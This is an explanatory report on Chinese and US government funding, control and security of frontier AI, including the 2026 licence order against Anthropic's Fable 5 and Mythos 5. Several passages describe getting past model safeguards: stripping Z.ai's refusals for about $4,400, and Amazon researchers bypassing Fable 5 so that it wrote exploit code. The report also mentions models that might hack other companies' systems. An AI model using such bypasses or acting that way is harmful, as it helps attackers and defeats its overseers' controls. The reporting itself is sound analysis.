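China discourages its companies from buying some American chips because it wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers. Its largest national funds also support chipmaking, and much less public money goes to the companies that train frontier models. China has also begun to restrict foreign access to its own researchers, companies and models.

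### Where the money comes from

Most state investment in AI passes through government guidance funds, which put public money into industries the state wants to build up. A national fund invests in regional funds. These invest in smaller funds, typically run by private investors, which buy shares in companies. In 2024, Chinese venture capital funds raised the least money in almost a decade, and state bodies supplied 82 percent of it.

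The announced totals are much larger than what companies receive. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts investors' commitments to the guidance funds at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024. That figure includes money not yet paid in, and it covers every favoured industry as well as public infrastructure. Without the infrastructure funds, commitments came to 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62 percent of the funds' fundraising target. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to firms connected with AI.

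| National fund | Launched | Announced size | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, phase 1 | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Stakes in the chipmakers SMIC and YMTC and in equipment suppliers |
| Chip fund, phase 2 | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Chips |
| Chip fund, phase 3 | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; part went to the AI fund below |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Young AI companies, including 1 billion yuan for DeepSeek |
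| National venture capital guidance fund | Late 2025 | 100 billion yuan | More than 25 deals in AI, quantum technology, medicine and other fields |

Adding up the table would count some money twice, because the AI fund draws partly on the third phase of the chip fund. Some figures also mix public and private money. For example, Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April about China's new $138 billion venture fund. That figure appears to be the trillion yuan that the fund is meant to attract from regional and private investors over its lifetime, which is ten times the size of the fund itself.

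DeepSeek's first outside funding round shows how small the state's share can be. The state AI fund put in 1 billion yuan of the more than 50 billion raised when the round closed in June 2026, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), although War on the Rocks had described the fund as leading the round during the talks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed 20 billion and the internet company Tencent 10 billion. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) describes a regulatory filing that valued the company at more than 350 billion yuan, so the state's money bought about 0.3 percent of it.

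But the state fund got better terms than the other investors. They had to join a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights, while the state fund invested directly and kept its votes, The Decoder reported. DeepSeek wanted state-backed investors because they could offer access to computing power as well as cash.

Local governments help with running costs. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that at least 17 cities had promised start-ups vouchers for computing power, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. In November 2025 it reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips need more electricity for the same work, so part of this subsidy only offsets a cost of the government's own chip policy. The government is also a customer, and late in 2025 it added AI chips from Huawei and its rival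 Cambricon to a list that guides purchases by public bodies.

### What the money achieves

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published a joint report claiming that leading Chinese AI developers withstand heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. The report is a case for restricting Chinese models made by legislators in a rival country, and part of it is classified. DeepSeek's funding round supports the claim that the state owns shares in these companies, but not the idea that they depend mainly on state money.

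State support hasn't given Chinese developers anything like American budgets. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. The Chinese AI fund's entire 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, would cover less than five days of that spending. Cheap power, loans and local grants would narrow the gap, but they would have to be enormous to close it.

Much of the money is also wasted. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move on, so they tend to back whatever Beijing has just named as a priority. More than 500 data centre projects were proposed in 2023 and 2024. Many data centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and more than 100 projects have been scrapped. Private investors add to the pressure for quick results, because more than 80 percent of Chinese venture deals let them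 demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target.

Wang argues that this waste still gets the state what it wants. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, most of them similar, and competition between them cut the price of using a model by more than 90 percent. Cheap models spread through the economy, and a crowded home market pushes the surviving companies to sell abroad. Electric cars followed the same path. About 400 of 500 Chinese ventures closed, but BYD, one of the survivors, now sells more battery-powered cars than any other company. The comparison is weaker for frontier models, because subsidized carmakers could buy everything they needed, but Chinese AI developers cannot lawfully import Nvidia's best chips, however much money the state gives them.

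### Racing to AGI or spreading AI

Chan (2026) argues in *Does China care about AGI?* that China's government mostly wants to put useful AI into factories, hospitals and public services, whereas many American officials assume it is racing to build AGI. The national AI plan of 2017 mentions AGI once, in passing. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, does not refer to it directly. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The German research institute MERICS considers these numbers aspirations that guide the efforts of officials and companies.

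The other side cites China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March. The draft called on the country to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as translated in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that this is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would make the goal much more ordinary.

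The translation matters less than it used to. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the new plan deals separately with "general-purpose large models", which suggests that the other term now means something more ambitious. Even the older use was ambiguous. Chan supports the modest reading with a 2023 article from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, but that article also calls the technology "strong AI" and compares its reasoning to a person's.

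The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the strongest claim about the government's interest in AGI. It describes the state building computing centres, funding research and setting standards, while companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. It also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the final goal. His statements are good evidence of Alibaba's aims but much weaker evidence of the government's.

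Chan proposes judging the Chinese government by its actions. If it were racing to build AGI, it would import as many Nvidia chips as it could, take over companies' data centres to pool their computing power, and stop developers from publishing their best models. In February 2026 Chan saw no sign of any of these. These tests aren't conclusive, though, because a government could want AGI but expect it to take decades. It would sensibly accept worse chips for a few years to build an industry that Washington can't cut off.

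Many Chinese researchers expect a slow route to human-level AI. American laboratories mostly bet on an intelligence explosion, while Chinese scientists more often argue that human-level intelligence requires a body, so that a system can act in the physical world and learn from the results. Qian suggests that the chip shortage encourages this view, because China's factories and robots would be an advantage if it were right. At the AGI-Next summit in January, Tencent's chief AI scientist argued that once someone has shown a technique works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, a belief that leaves little reason to fear coming second.

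Chinese companies' actions may matter more than officials' writings. In February 2026 MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither described this as a step towards self-improving AI, though an American laboratory probably would have. The state's AI fund also bought its shares in DeepSeek after Liang had told investors that AGI research came before short-term profit. The public evidence suggests that the government puts adoption first and lets companies pursue AGI mostly at their own expense.

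### No merged national project

At least eight serious Chinese developers still compete for customers, staff and investors. No publicly known project resembles the one in *AI 2027*, in which the Chinese government pools the country's researchers and new chips under one company. The government is building a nationwide computing network, but this is a long-term attempt to make better use of scattered data centres.

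A small secret project could exist, but one as large as the scenario's would be harder to hide, because it would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot would then probably stop releasing competitive models, which they haven't done.

China comes closest to a national mobilisation in chips. Chan told Congress that it has a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make almost everything in the chip supply chain itself, with Huawei coordinating factories and equipment makers. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American controls. Chinese chips already made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a type that only ASML sells, but commercial use is probably years away.

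### Why companies give their models away

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to release open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Li Zixuan, a Z.ai director, said the company changed its mind about releasing weights after DeepSeek became famous by publishing R1. Customers could try Z.ai's model for free, and some would then pay for related services. Li also said that Americans would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers, so publishing the weights was the only way into the US market.

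The chip shortage also gives Chinese start-ups a reason to publish their models' weights. In May Liang told investors that China has only 5 percent of America's computing power. A start-up with few chips can't easily serve millions of users while training its next model, but if it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own chips. Companies with more computing power are less open. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and Alibaba held back the best version of Qwen 3.6, though it published the weights of its top models again with Qwen 3.8.

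The government benefits when Chinese developers publish their models for free. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model without waiting for its developer. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run the model on their own machines, where they can use classified data and no supplier can cut them off. Free models also win goodwill abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, through which China promises to help poorer countries use AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" Chinese technical standards.

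Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) adds a more aggressive motive, which is to undermine the income of American developers that charge for access. Cheap open models would do this whether or not the Chinese government intended it. The timing also suggests that companies released open models first and the state then saw the advantages, although official plans have praised open-source technology since 2017.

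### The House committees' warning

The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presents open weights as a trap. It compares them with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

The committees did find wide use of Chinese models. They reported that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the largest open-model website over the past year. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises their three case studies:

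- Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day.
- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. This became public only when an outside developer recognised it.
- DoorDash has approved and used 25 families of Chinese models.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Network equipment needs parts and updates from its maker, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. A developer could still gain influence over companies that depend on its next model. The committees note that some new licences already require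 large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Security is a better reason for concern. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. They also cite an estimate that someone removed most of the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for $4,400, cutting its refusal rate for dangerous requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. But the removal of safeguards would be a problem with any capable open-weight model, Chinese or not.

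Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with limited exceptions.

### Whether China will keep its best models at home

In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a sign that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

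Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best AI. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended the meetings, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. The talks covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Park's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Its Most Advanced AI Models* reported that officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund start-ups.

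At a meeting that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May, the law professor Chen Bing proposed dividing such limits into three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would stay closed, with narrow exceptions. The proposal is not law, and Trivium China (2026) notes that China has no standard procedure for blocking a model before its release.

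Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights three weeks after the talks. In August Webster asked whether officials would tolerate an open model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. If that finding is right, a Chinese company has already released a model with the level of capability that many observers expected to trigger a ban.

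Officials may think it is safe to wait. Chinese models usually trail American ones by some months, so any unexpected danger should appear in the United States first. Few people outside large organisations can run the biggest models at full capacity, and China's most capable adversary already has better ones. Restrictions would also drive away customers and weaken China's promise to share AI with poorer countries, as Semafor pointed out.

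A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* observed that it is unclear whether officials mainly fear dangerous models or the loss of know-how. The proposed theft offence and funding limits suggest that they are at least partly worried about losing know-how. If so, China could let companies keep publishing weights while stopping them from describing how they made the models. That would protect the companies' algorithmic insights, which foreigners can't easily recover from the weights.

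### Meta's purchase of Manus

China has already gone further in controlling who may own its AI companies. Manus, which makes AI agents, began as a Chinese start-up and moved its headquarters to Singapore after American investors backed it. Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal. In March officials called the two founders to Beijing for meetings, then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026).

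On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to reverse it (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in Chinese AI under investment rules that took effect in 2021.

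The Wall Street Journal reported the next day that Meta was preparing to comply. The authorities had given the companies several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*. Neither company had yet confirmed the preparations.

A complete reversal would be difficult, because Meta had owned Manus for four months and Manus employees were already working in Meta's Singapore office. The parties could return the shares and money easily enough, but Meta's engineers can't unlearn what they have learned. A person familiar with the order told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Decoder, that it was meant to deter similar deals. It probably will, since founders now know that moving to Singapore doesn't stop Beijing from intervening.

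The government may also restrict American investment before it leads to a purchase. In April Bloomberg reported a plan to require leading technology companies to get approval before accepting American capital, according to Creative Collaboration's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* (2026). No official confirmed the plan. The United States already restricts such investments, so a start-up could need permission from both governments.

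### Limits on travel and foreign technology

The Manus founders are an extreme case of a wider policy. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Those who travelled had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

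Travel limits can keep research secrets from leaking, but they also cut researchers off from discussions with foreign colleagues. This hurts companies that are behind and learn much from foreign work. Such limits may also make talented people more reluctant to return home.

China also limits foreign hardware. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), officials have also pressed AI developers to use Chinese hardware, but have not put the same pressure on them to stop distilling foreign models. That fits a policy of reducing dependence on things Washington can withhold, since a model keeps what it has learned from distillation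 even if access to the foreign model is later cut off.

China officially justifies these limits partly on security grounds. In July 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. The ministry regularly publishes such warnings on social media. They remind the public of real espionage methods, but they also help justify buying Chinese products, so they are poor evidence that a particular foreign product is unsafe.

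### Accusations against American intelligence

China also accuses the United States of stealing its technology. In December 2024 its national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT, reported two suspected American intelligence operations against Chinese technology organisations. In one, attackers allegedly got into a materials research institute's document security system and used its software updates to infect more than 270 computers. In the other, they allegedly broke into the email server of a large energy and digital technology company.

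CNCERT published more detail in January 2025. As part of its case about the institute, CNCERT said the attackers worked Monday to Friday, during the day and early evening on the American east coast, and took American holidays off. Security researchers often use such evidence, including against Chinese hackers, but it is weak on its own. Other countries share those hours, and a careful attacker can fake a working day.

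That same month, as R1 was becoming famous, DeepSeek suffered a series of cyberattacks. The Chinese security company Qi An Xin traced attempts to guess users' passwords to internet addresses in the United States. The addresses do not show who was responsible, because attackers routinely work through rented or hijacked computers in other countries.

In the most detailed recent accusation, made in October 2025, the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time, first through employees' phones and later with 42 hacking tools. CNCERT published a technical account, but outsiders could not examine the infected machines. The claim is plausible because documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA had earlier broken into Huawei's servers. None of these cases includes public proof that an American agency has stolen a Chinese company's model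 weights or training methods.

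## The US government as funder, customer and guard

Private companies pay for almost all frontier AI development in the United States. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more from private investors that September.

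The US government owns part of a chipmaker and helps companies get land, power and permits, but it has no equivalent of the Chinese state fund that bought shares in DeepSeek. It is also a large customer. It is weaker as a guard, because it can advise AI companies on keeping spies out but has few powers to make them follow that advice.

### Public money

| Recipient | Announced | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
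| Intel | August 2025 | $8.9 billion | A 9.9 percent stake, without a seat on the board |
| Constellation, a power company | November 2025 | $1 billion loan | Restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, planned for 2027, to supply Microsoft |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | June and July 2025 | Up to $200 million each | AI prototypes for the military |
| Genesis Mission | December 2025 | Over $320 million | AI for scientific research |
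| xLight, a start-up | December 2025 | Up to $150 million | A stake in a developer of lasers for chipmaking machines |

The government took its Intel shares in return for $5.7 billion of unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and $3.2 billion for secure military chips, all of which it had already awarded to the company. Intel makes few of the chips that train frontier models.

The CHIPS Act has done more for AI through TSMC, which was awarded up to $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell AI chips made there. But the chips had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to their memory, so Nvidia still depended on the island.

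President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy must connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI agents that can help plan and run experiments. The order gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem, but it provided no money. In December the department announced $320 million in funding, equal to a little over four hours of the four big technology companies' combined planned spending for 2026. It also signed cooperation agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

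Most of the computing power the department announced in 2025 had yet to be built, including a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The mission is meant to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials, not to build a frontier model.

Land and permits cost the government little but may help companies more than funding does, since even a well-funded developer can wait years for an electricity connection. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. The Department of Energy offered land at four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

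The government gave up some leverage over AI companies at the same time. An order President Biden signed in January 2025 would have required companies that leased federal land for AI data centres to adopt strict laboratory security, but Trump revoked it that July.

### Contracts and the quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon's four contracts with frontier developers are capped at $200 million each, for a total of at most $800 million, less than the big companies spend in half a day. The developers may receive much less. Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google asked for less than 50 cents. The companies presumably hoped to charge more once officials depended on their products.

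In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models. Nextgov reported that it had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. In June 2026 Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

Intelligence agencies rarely disclose what they buy. One sign of the expected demand is Amazon's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest up to $50 billion of its own money in computing for government customers, including those with classified work. Amazon hopes to earn the money back from the agencies.

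The government has also used its position as a customer to pressure a developer. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply-chain risk", and the Pentagon formally did so in March. Anthropic went to court to challenge the label, which is normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

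The dispute also hurt the government. In June Nextgov reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the company says is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The NSA is one of the agencies meant to help AI companies defend themselves.

### Who guards the laboratories

The NSA's AI Security Center, opened in 2023, publishes advice on running AI systems securely and works with companies on threats from foreign states. The FBI investigates thefts and can warn a company that a foreign intelligence service is interested in its staff. The FBI is usually most useful after a theft has happened. In Linwei Ding's case, for example, Google found the uploads itself.

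CAISI, the AI centre at the government's standards institute, mainly tests what models can do. In May 2026 it made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. Such tests help officials judge which models most need protection, but they don't show whether a spy could copy the weights.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. It also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. These instructions apply to agencies, and companies can decline the help and ignore the standards.

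Congress went slightly further in the defence act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. It told the Pentagon to write security requirements covering theft, tampering and insider threats, and to put them into its contracts for the AI it buys. In the intelligence act passed with the defence act, Congress told the NSA's centre to produce guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

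| Measure | What it asks of AI companies | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon security requirements | Protect AI sold to the Pentagon | Only on contractors, once in a contract |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Publish how they secure unreleased model weights | Yes, for large developers |
| NSA guidance | Follow its security advice | No |
| CAISI agreements | Submit models for testing | No |
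| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Give the government early access to some models | No |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Set up internal controls and outside audits | No |

No federal law requires a company to secure its model weights to a particular level, let alone SL5, the level RAND designed to stop the most capable states. Even California's law mostly requires a company to publish a plan and follow it.

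The June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director decide, using classified tests, which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the two may choose those partners together. The order mentions theft by adversaries as a concern, but its instructions are about defending computer systems against hackers, and none directs an agency to help a laboratory protect its model weights from theft.

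The September accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, is similar. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor and a board committee. These controls are meant to catch dangerous models, such as ones that hack into other companies' systems, rather than thieves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

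### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that defend important software.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

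The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a minor bypass in which Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration.

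The company ran those tests itself and had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But if the results are accurate, the order kept foreigners from getting help that a Chinese company was already offering.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department can send a company a private "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used these letters to stop particular sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

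Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two powers the letter cites. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither fit this case well. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model, and the department had long held that such remote use, like the use of rented chips, was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it didn't already have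 that power. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order before the end of the month, which left little for a court to block. The central question of whether export law lets the government decide who may use an American model therefore remains open.

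### What followed

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

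Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious bypasses quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common standard for the industry. These promises are voluntary, but the company made them while announcing the end of an 18-day shutdown that the government could repeat.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, DW reported, and OpenAI agreed. The executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme and ruled out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. Ten days later the administration imposed a licence requirement anyway, under a different law. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme now has to consider what might happen if it declines.

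The US still has no standing control on frontier models. The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered some model weights. So if the government wanted to restrict a model again at short notice, it would probably send another private letter.

### The AI Force

On 19 September Trump announced on social media that he was creating an "AI Force", which he compared to the Space Force, the military branch created in his first term. He also said he would soon name a new AI adviser. Pantazi (2026), in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*, noted that he offered few details of the AI Force's role, budget or place in the government. Three days later its mission and legal authority were still unclear, according to Graham (2026), in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*.

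The AI Force was only a proposal in September. Congress had to pass a law to establish the Space Force, and a new military branch for AI would need one too. Trump could create an office or task force with that name by himself, but he would need Congress to give it a substantial budget. The announcement suggests that the force would do something other than guard laboratories. Trump wrote that the government would not "hinder or stifle" AI and would use existing criminal and civil law against bad behaviour.

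### Spying on foreign AI

In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that made gathering intelligence on rivals' operations against the American AI industry a top priority. Officials had 90 days to recommend changes to intelligence priorities so that agencies would better detect threats to AI and chipmaking. They had 180 days to identify the most critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways a foreign state could disrupt them. The published text directs intelligence agencies to watch people who might steal American AI, but does not direct them to steal other countries' AI.

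The AI Action Plan recommends that agencies collect and share intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. This would include learning how good an unreleased Chinese model is, how many chips its developer has and whether the Chinese military uses the model.

It is unclear how much of Biden's memorandum still applies. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025 and had officials review the policies that followed from it. His June 2026 directive covered some of the same subjects. The government's detailed list of intelligence priorities is secret, so changes to it might not become public.

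The best public precedent for such spying is Shotgiant, an NSA operation against Huawei. *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* described it in March 2014, using documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. The NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, read executives' email and obtained the source code of some products. It wanted to find out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military, and to understand Huawei's equipment well enough to spy on other countries that bought it.

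Source code was to Huawei roughly what weights and training methods are to an AI developer, so the operation shows that an American agency will take a Chinese company's most valuable technical secrets if it sees a security reason. The United States says it does not pass such secrets to American companies to help them compete, and a directive President Obama issued in January 2014 allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect national security. This is a real difference from a state that steals for its own industry, but it would not stop the NSA from copying a Chinese model to study it.

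American agencies have less reason to steal model weights than Chinese agencies do, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and most of these are less capable than American ones. American agencies would be more interested in unreleased models, evidence of smuggled chips and plans for military use. The September advisory on distillation may be based partly on intelligence of this kind.

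The public knows very little about US spying on foreign AI. The government publishes the total budget of its main intelligence programme ($76.5 billion in 2024), but not how much of it is spent on foreign AI. No one has confirmed a case of an American agency taking a Chinese developer's weights, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since Shotgiant, the NSA's operation against Huawei, also stayed secret until Snowden's leak.

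### Whether the government should be more involved

A company can't defend itself well against a foreign intelligence service without help from its own government. The NSA may know which software flaws a foreign state is exploiting, and the FBI can investigate an employee's foreign ties in ways a private employer can't. Better vetting might have revealed Ding's company in Shanghai sooner.

Government involvement does not guarantee better security. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. Such records can include debts, relatives abroad and past drug use, which could help someone find people to bribe or blackmail. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Giving officials early access to a frontier model also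 gives spies more people to target.

The worry about concentrated power now has a real example. In 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a security risk after a dispute over surveillance and weapons, then shut off its best models with an unpublished letter. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the administration was punishing Anthropic, since Amazon's report was real. But there was no published standard by which the company or the public could judge the decision. Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided there were outside assessments and protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such a system into law.

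How much government involvement would slow research depends on its form. A 30-day review before release would use up a quarter of the roughly four-month lead that the best closed models have held over open-weight ones in 2026. This would noticeably hurt the developer commercially, but it could still use the model for its own research during the review. Compartmentalizing information, requiring clearances and banning outside connections would interfere with the research itself. Some people would accept these drawbacks and go as far as a full state-led project.

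The loss of foreign-born staff may be the most serious drawback. MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Security clearances normally go only to citizens. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign employees could exclude the people a company needs to fix a dangerous model, and over time would make it much harder to recruit from abroad.

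Vetting would be a much smaller burden if the government vetted only the people with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit that group to a few dozen, and a company could fill those jobs with citizens if it had to. Protecting algorithmic insights in the same way would be a far greater burden, because most of the research staff know them.

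## Gulf states' purchase of AI computing power

The US government has few powers to make AI companies guard their models at home, and it has also approved plans for some of the world's largest AI data centres in the Persian Gulf. Since May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which have no frontier developer, have been using their money, land and energy to get American chips, and the chance to run American models on their own soil. By December 2026 they had plans for several gigawatts of capacity and had switched on very little of it. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

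### MGX, G42 and Humain

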